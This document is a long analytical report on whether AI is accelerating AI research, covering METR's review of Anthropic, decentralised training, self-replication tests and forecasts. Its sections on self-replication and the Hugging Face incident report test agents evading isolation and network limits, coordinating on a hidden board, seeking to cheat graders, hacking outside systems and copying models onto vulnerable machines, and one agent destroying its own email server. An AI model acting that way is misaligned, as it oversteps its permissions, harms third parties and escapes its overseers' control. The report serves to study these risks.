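Giving each researcher nine assistants would not produce a tenfold uplift, because of the parallel penalty. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

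Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. Their reports only weakly support the calculation, because staff have probably overestimated their gains before.

Kwa expected research to double in speed at an uplift of only about 3.5. That calculation gives labour slightly more weight, requires only a doubling of research speed, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. It also implies a much smaller speed-up in the spring, when an uplift of 2.5 would have made research about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half to two thirds of progress, the overall pace would have risen 1.3- to 1.4-fold, near the bottom of METR's range for October.

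Either something therefore changed between spring and autumn, or one of the estimates is wrong. The uplift could have risen quickly as Anthropic's staff got access to stronger models. Alternatively, labour may matter more than these formulas assume, or AI may have contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes. The redacted evidence may settle this for METR, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

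### Anthropic's warning threshold

These estimates matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Over the year, Anthropic has publicly described itself as increasingly close to that threshold. In April 2026 it said that the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling and that AI was helping mostly with engineering. In August it wrote in its public risk report that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". By early November, it was warning investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

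The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

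METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra says that Anthropic appears to have crossed it by now. The policy's wording leaves some doubt because it refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR's headline figure uses a 19-month average. If progress was faster towards the end of that period, 1.9 times the average falls short of the threshold.

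Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. It accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic's staff survey had too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much the report relied on non-public evidence.

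Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing what could become the largest share sale in history when METR published its assessment. Investors might pay more for a company whose product helps to build its own successor. But Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than METR's in November, which would be surprising if the company were trying to exaggerate. A low estimate also benefited Anthropic, however, by keeping it below its threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

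METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

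Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable because details of how AI accelerates research could help competitors do the same. But it doesn't justify giving only METR access to the redacted material, since a second independent team could also review it without publishing it.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

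Both companies use AI to write most of their code, but only one has measured a faster pace. The difference could be real, perhaps because Anthropic gives its agents more independence or uses them for more of the work that affects model quality. It could also come from measurement, since each company uses its own index and baseline, and the same progress might look steady on one index but accelerating on the other. The 1.4-fold estimate for all developers is consistent with some companies having sped up much more than others.

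Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The interview was reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, which is much broader than a loop that keeps speeding up.

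The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. AI could then account for much of the recent progress even if progress isn't accelerating. The lab might also have sped up since October, but a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published before METR's assessment, shows a large rise in activity, but its figures on agent work, tokens and experiments do not measure the pace of progress. Researchers' token use grew far more than the number of experiments they ran, so counts of tokens or lines of code are weak evidence of acceleration.

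### Which part of the loop has become stronger?

A faster pace alone does not show that the loop can keep accelerating itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about the link from capability to labour. That link seems much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in useful work. Some of the recent progress also came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made improvements easier to find, which suggests that research effort yields slightly more progress than Davidson had thought. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to rely more on this second explanation to account for it.

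The findings are weaker evidence on whether scarce computing power will hold research back, but Davidson argues that they rule out the strongest versions of that view, because labour has already roughly doubled the pace. In the earlier table of elasticities, a value of 0.5 capped research effort at twice its starting level, however much labour a company added. If Cotra is right that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, research effort has already reached or passed that cap. With an elasticity of 0.7, the cap would be about fivefold, and a company could match everything METR observed at Anthropic and still reach the cap later.

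## Could agents outside any company's control keep improving themselves?

The speed-up that METR measured happened at Anthropic, a single company that decides which changes to keep and trains the next model. No one has that role in a network with many owners, and no one would have it among copies that nobody can switch off.

### Improvement that nobody plans

Tools, prompts and skills that one owner publishes can spread to other owners' agents, which may then improve them. For example, an agent that keeps misreading the dates on invoices might work out a fix and publish it as a short file of instructions, which another owner's agent might later extend to tax forms.

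*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes much further, arguing that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. The agents might form groups that act like corporations, and might also trade in agent economies like those described earlier. An agent that couldn't do part of a job would buy that part from another agent, so the general ability would belong to the network.

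This explains how a network could become broadly capable, but not why its progress would speed up. Plumbers, electricians and bricklayers can together build a house that none of them could build alone, but they may take just as long to build a similar one the next year. For progress to be self-reinforcing, the network's reproduction number has to be above 1, meaning that each useful tool leads to more than one other of equal value.

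Nobody knows whether a real network would be above or below 1. Many owners will try more kinds of things than one company's copies would, which should help. But a fix for one model may not work with another, owners may keep their best tools private, and every owner has to sort good files from useless or malicious ones. The coordination losses described earlier also apply to networks.

There is little public evidence from real networks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents 16 case studies covering six agents with human owners, lasting memory and the freedom to act without approval for each step. One agent destroyed its own email server to protect a secret, but it also consistently refused more than 14 versions of an attack meant to slip it malicious instructions. The cases help in judging how such agents behave, but they don't measure whether one agent's improvements help others to make more.

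A better test would give two agents the same model, one with the network's newest tools and the other with the tools of six months earlier, and ask both to write the next tool. If the models differed, the result would be hard to interpret, because companies keep releasing better models and the whole network improves whenever its owners switch to one. That improvement comes from outside the network, so it would not count towards self-sustaining acceleration.

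### Training a model on scattered machines

Agents can improve their harnesses on a single machine, but those gains may run out if the model stays the same. Producing a stronger model requires training, normally on thousands of processors with very fast connections between them.

Home internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 by the simplest method, over typical home connections, would take 5,000 years. Newer methods need much less communication because each participant trains a copy of the model alone for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed.

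*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large training run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them once every 30 training steps. A program scored a sample of the updates by checking whether each one improved the model's predictions, and selected which updates to use. Hardware owners who don't trust one another can therefore already train a model together.

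The table compares such runs with Grok 4's, which Epoch AI listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run. Companies may have done larger ones since. Training compute is measured in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) and is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

| Training run | Parameters | Training compute | How many times more Grok 4 used |
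|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 |
| Grok 4 | not given | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |

Pluralis-8B is the closest example of what ordinary computer owners could train together. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics processors, trained it in 40 days while joining and leaving freely. They were 63% as efficient as a data centre. At the same speed, that network would need more than 2,000 years to perform as much computation as Grok 4's training used.

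Each participant in training Covenant-72B used data-centre hardware, at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. On standard tests the model scores about the same as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but finds it a bit old-fashioned now. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports training a 100-billion-parameter model over the internet at about 65% of data-centre speed. But this was an early run, and a model's size doesn't show how much training it has had.

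The largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that decentralised training will catch up by 2030, because the networks would have to attract so many processors. Those processors do exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But most of the rest belongs to owners with other uses for it.

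A network can improve itself by producing a better model than the one it already uses, even if the new model is behind the frontier. It can start from a model whose parameters anyone can download. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which each machine can do separately. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines helped to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further in this way. Reinforcement learning on an existing model is probably the most realistic way for a network with many owners to improve its models, but it depends on tasks that a program can score reliably and on somebody having paid for the original model.

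### What a runaway copy would need

Autonomous replication, as researchers call this threat, begins when a model runs somewhere its developer can't reach. The model finds other computers and installs copies of itself, which then do the same. Researchers quoted in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) warn that shutting down one machine then achieves little. But defenders can stop the spread without catching every copy at once because, as in an epidemic, the copies will die out if each makes fewer than one more, on average, before someone shuts it down.

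The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, lists four things an agent needs to replicate itself: model weights, computers to run them on, money or other resources, and persistence (continued access to those computers). To improve themselves, the copies also need a way to test changes.

The models in those tests are now old. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they all failed the kind of identity check that financial services use. They also struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running. The tests covered each skill separately, so even a perfect score would not have proved that a model could combine them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that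 several of these abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group in the United States, tested the steps in sequence. An agent had to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model and harness there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Some copies then repeated the process on another machine. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

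These results need large qualifications. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the researchers had made the target computers vulnerable on purpose. Claude and GPT also had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a model that anyone can download. This second generation was weaker than the first, and the Qwen models succeeded in only 6% to 33% of their own attempts. The agents were also told to replicate, so the experiment didn't test whether they would choose to.

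### Could a copy pay its own way?

A copy must earn at least its running costs unless it steals computing power or has a sponsor. Suppose it has a 40-hour time horizon, like the best current agents, and a k of 0.7 on the Weibull curve described earlier. Work that would take a person an hour takes the copy 80 steps at 22 cents each, or $17.60. It sells finished jobs at a human rate of $150 an hour. Someone has to check every attempt, which takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the job and is billed at the same hourly rate.

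| Length of job for a person | Chance of success per attempt | Income | Computing | Checking | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80% | $1,200 | $180 | $300 | $720 |
| 40 hours | 50% | $6,000 | $1,410 | $2,400 | $2,190 |
| 160 hours | 16% | $24,000 | $17,500 | $29,900 | −$23,400 |

The costs include failed attempts. On a job of four working weeks, the agent needs about six attempts per success and loses money, mainly because people have to check every attempt. If a program could check them for free, the same job would make about $6,500 in profit. The agent would also break even on this job if its horizon grew to about 78 hours, which is less than four months away if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

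The price is the weakest assumption, because companies can sell the same kind of work openly and competition would push the price down towards their costs. A runaway copy would have the same costs, plus the difficulty of finding customers and receiving payment without a legal identity. In theory, it could still earn enough from short jobs to keep running.

Agents would find it much easier to copy themselves than to train a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and that the same money would buy a data centre large enough for a frontier training run. With a surplus of $2,190 from each week-long job, the copies would need to complete nearly 14 million jobs to buy such a data centre. Renting would cost less, but it is hard to rent a large cluster without anyone asking who the customer is.

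A criminal could solve some of these problems by providing money and an identity. The experts Live Science interviewed worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about agents operating outside anyone's control. The criminal might control the agents, at least at first, but neither the developer nor the police could simply switch them off.

### The Hugging Face attack

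In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways around both restrictions and set up a shared message board.

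Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

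Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. It knew a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

Each agent stopped when its run ended, but the group continued, and later agents could read what earlier ones had learned. An agent had left the first message in May, during a training run. In early July, OpenAI happened to erase the messages when it rebuilt the affected system after an outage. Other agents had set up a new board by July 8, and a newcomer soon took over much of the coordination. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many runs ended on July 12. Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

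This is weaker evidence of persistence as RepliBench defines it. The agents never had to find somewhere to run their model or pay for the computing, because OpenAI kept starting new runs on its own machines, which it could also shut down.

The attack is better evidence that improvements can build up without anyone directing them. Agents with different tasks divided the work and reused one another's discoveries, and METR concluded that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. They did so within days, even though they sometimes got in one another's way. The group improved its shared knowledge, tools and access, but OpenAI's account reports no agent copying or retraining a model's weights. Neither investigation measured whether the group was getting faster at improving itself.

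The agents also lacked a reliable evaluator. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks, but they had read a public description of the test and believed that the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist, without improving their scores.

Other agents might not have behaved this way. Some declined to take part, and OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. That is reassuring about agents whose owners keep the safeguards on, but someone who deliberately released a model could remove them.

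### Which conditions are met?

| Condition | Network with many owners | Copies outside anyone's control |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Met, since owners can rent or download models | Met for downloadable models |
| Computing power to run agents | Met | Shown on deliberately vulnerable machines |
| Income | Met, since owners pay | Possible on paper, but unproven |
| Persistence | Met while the agents are useful to their owners | Unproven against people trying to stop them |
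| A way to test changes | Good for code, weak for research judgement | The same, with fewer resources for experiments |
| Computing power to train a stronger model | Enough to adjust existing models, far too little for a frontier run | Missing |
| Each gain makes the next one easier | Not established | Not established |

A network with many owners therefore has most of what it needs to keep improving its tools and some of what it needs to improve its models. It will probably keep improving, but mainly as fast as companies supply new models. Uncontrolled copies are in a much worse position. They could edit their harnesses and perhaps spread, but they would struggle to produce a successor better than the models anyone can download.

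Better algorithms could weaken the limit on training. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, then three years after Grok 4 a model of the same quality will take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to study proteins, could have supplied that much computation in about 100 days. Training on scattered machines would add losses, up to sixfold for 10,000 machines according to Epoch AI's rough extrapolation. The improved algorithms would also have to become public. Even then, the copies would need as many computers as the largest volunteer project in history, and the companies' own models would have had three more years of development.

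## What do forecasters predict, and by what methods?

Forecasters have focused almost entirely on the companies that train the leading models. Even so, their central estimates range from early 2027 to about 2050, partly because they predict different milestones, from automating a company's coding to outperforming professionals in every office job.

### What the milestones mean

Several of the terms below come from the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group introduced its current forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

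| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| AI R&D parity | An AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
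| 99% automation | AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as one expert panel defines it | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour |

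A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while its engineers were still useful, as long as losing them would do less harm than losing the AI. SAR is harder because AI must also replace the people who decide what to try. TED-AI also covers law, medicine and every other profession, so it could come long after SAR if skill at AI research doesn't transfer easily to other fields.

### The AI Futures Model

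The AI Futures Model simulates progress at a leading company as a loop. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Faster coding allows more experiments, within the limits of the available processors, and better taste makes each experiment more useful. Both speed up gains in software efficiency, which raise effective compute and so let AI take over more of the work.

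A simulated company first automates its coding, then its research taste. In the final stage, AI researchers better than any human work towards superintelligence, which the project defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automating coding alone might not speed up research much. The project's 90% interval for the rate of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2.0 to 201.

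Research taste matters more in the later stages, and the model measures it in standard deviations among human researchers. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the model's rate of improvement as three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. Only about one researcher in 700 is that far above average, so an AI that started at the average would reach that level within a year, or within six months if progress were twice as fast. Better taste would itself speed up progress, shortening the time further.

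The model has 33 parameters. Each forecaster supplies a range of plausible values for each one, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The forecast consists of the dates when the simulated companies reach a milestone.

One of the most important inputs is the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need. The project first estimated this from METR's time horizons. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo now put the requirement at an 80% horizon of one year and the current doubling time at four months. Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, had an 80% horizon of about three hours. Getting from there to a working year would take 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at a constant rate, which gives a date around mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median was a year earlier, in mid-2028, because the model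 doesn't hold the doubling time constant.

The assumption about shrinking doubling times can have a far larger effect. Thomas Kwa calculates in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to add two other ways to estimate the requirement. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on coding uplift, the speed-up that engineers get from AI. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x, and the doubling time at five months. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Growing from 1 to 19 takes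 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. METR's latest trial of software developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low. Starting from 1.2x would delay the date by a year. The doubling time is also a compromise. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, raises this to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

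The different methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters' medians were more than two years apart. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible.

### The update of 10 November

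METR's assessment of Anthropic led the project to move its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all expect SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

Their main new input is the pace of progress due to AI alone, which they put at 1.7 times the historical rate. This follows from METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold pace and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Splitting the speed-up multiplicatively gives 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7, so the choice of method hardly matters. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters much more. METR would not find a pace as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 surprising, and taking 80% of the extra pace in those cases gives an AI-driven pace of 1.2 or 2.6.

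Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date SAR:

| Method | How it works | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain parameters |
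| Uplift per index point | Extends the rise in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research productivity | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Reaches superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Extends the change in how much of its research and development AI carries out | Late 2027 |
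| Labour uplift | Extends staff reports of how much faster they work, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

The agreement between the methods is limited support for their dates because nearly all of their evidence comes from Anthropic. Two of the methods can use the same staff reports, so inflated reports would make both dates too early. But several of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late.

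The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because filtering the simulations treats a 1.7x pace as a fact. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a pace by November. If METR's findings were ten times as likely under a pace that high as under a lower one, a 4% chance would rise to only about 29%. That figure would be too low if the model was wrong, as Lifland and colleagues suspect, but then its remaining simulations would be an unreliable guide to what happens next. The filtered date also moves later when the simulations have to match an AI-driven pace of 1.2x in May 2026 as well.

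The forecast also depends on how the model treats taste. ronbodkin used Claude Fable 5.2 to build a variant that divides taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, which agents can practise because they eventually see the full-scale result. The other is judging whether a better measurement reflects real value, for which feedback is slow and easy to game. If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year, the variant puts TED-AI in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to rule out either date.

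### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In February 2026, Kwa built a much smaller model with deliberately conservative assumptions. AI never automates all research, and a plentiful supply of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. Research taste is not a separate skill. The model has two equations:

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As in the growth equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research depends on labour and on computing power. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with further gains.

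The term L / (1 − f) represents people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. With Kwa's α values of about 0.1 to 0.35, that increase makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast for a given amount of computing power. Much of the progress in the model therefore comes from the growing supply of chips.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.8, both within Kwa's ranges. Reaching 99% then takes about 1.2 million times as much effective compute. Kwa starts with software improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. At that pace, reaching 99% would take five and a half years, until mid-2031. In the full model, which has a median of 2032, automation speeds up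 research, but ideas get harder to find, and growth in staff and computing power slows after 2029.

By 2035, most simulations reach a software efficiency at least 1,000 times today's. Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The model gives a later date only when automation is slow and new ideas quickly become harder to find. But the parameters are educated guesses, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact year. Testing the model against the past is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

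Evidence since then suggests an earlier date. On the path just described, AI could do 57% of research tasks by October 2026, equivalent to a labour uplift of 2.3. Cotra estimates that the uplift at Anthropic is about tenfold, which would correspond to 90% of tasks. Starting from 90%, the same formula gives 99% in mid-2029 at Kwa's original pace, or in early 2028 at twice that pace. The gap between Kwa's 2032 and the project's 2027 therefore depends heavily on how much AI is speeding up researchers.

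Cotra argues that automation will speed researchers up more and more as AI improves. If this compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", which would be by November 2027. The extrapolation could fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the speedup from AI, or if researchers had to wait for experiments.

### Surveys and panels

Surveys collect the judgement of many people instead of relying on one model's assumptions. The survey closest to this report's subject is a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

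METR asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The deadline makes this question's condition hard to meet, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as in the earlier period, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast. The twofold pace that METR measured at Anthropic would not be enough, although METR compared it with a more recent baseline, when progress was probably already faster.

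METR also asked forecasters how certain results would change their answers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which would close most of the gap between the two groups. Success on day-long tasks would change their answers little, since many already expected it by 2027. The experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

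The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. There were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so another group could easily have produced different medians.

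The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

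These dates are late partly because the definition of AGI is strict. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, limits the cost, and requires most of the panel to agree that a system qualifies, which could happen some time after the system appears. An AI company could have SAR years before the panel declared AGI. The survey also closed six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

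In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median does not show how widely opinion ranges.

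The panel has not produced a probability of recursive self-improvement. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions from late 2025 that was meant to help assess it, but the questions were indirect. The institute asked, for example, when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Companies that small could reach this value without recursive self-improvement, which could also go on for years inside companies with thousands of employees.

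The average expert on the panel expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has followed the "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% probability that the scenario will happen, because a forecaster could be almost certain that it won't and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it has. The institute first reported the figure as a probability and corrected this after the criticism described in *Introducing LEAP*.

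### Individual judgements

Some of the best-known forecasts come from people at AI companies. These forecasters can draw on evidence that outsiders don't see, but their employers benefit if investors expect rapid progress. Apolo quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a chance of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Clark says he came to this view reluctantly and from public information. Reaching this milestone, like other forms of full automation, would not by itself mean that progress was speeding up.

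Two founders of Google DeepMind have given dates for AGI, but not for self-improvement. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg's 65% estimate is provisional. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Legg's "minimal AGI" is a lower bar than the expert panel's AGI, so the gap between his 2028 date and the panel's 2050 date overstates their disagreement.

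Independent commentators have also given shorter timelines since METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50% and, unless there is a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

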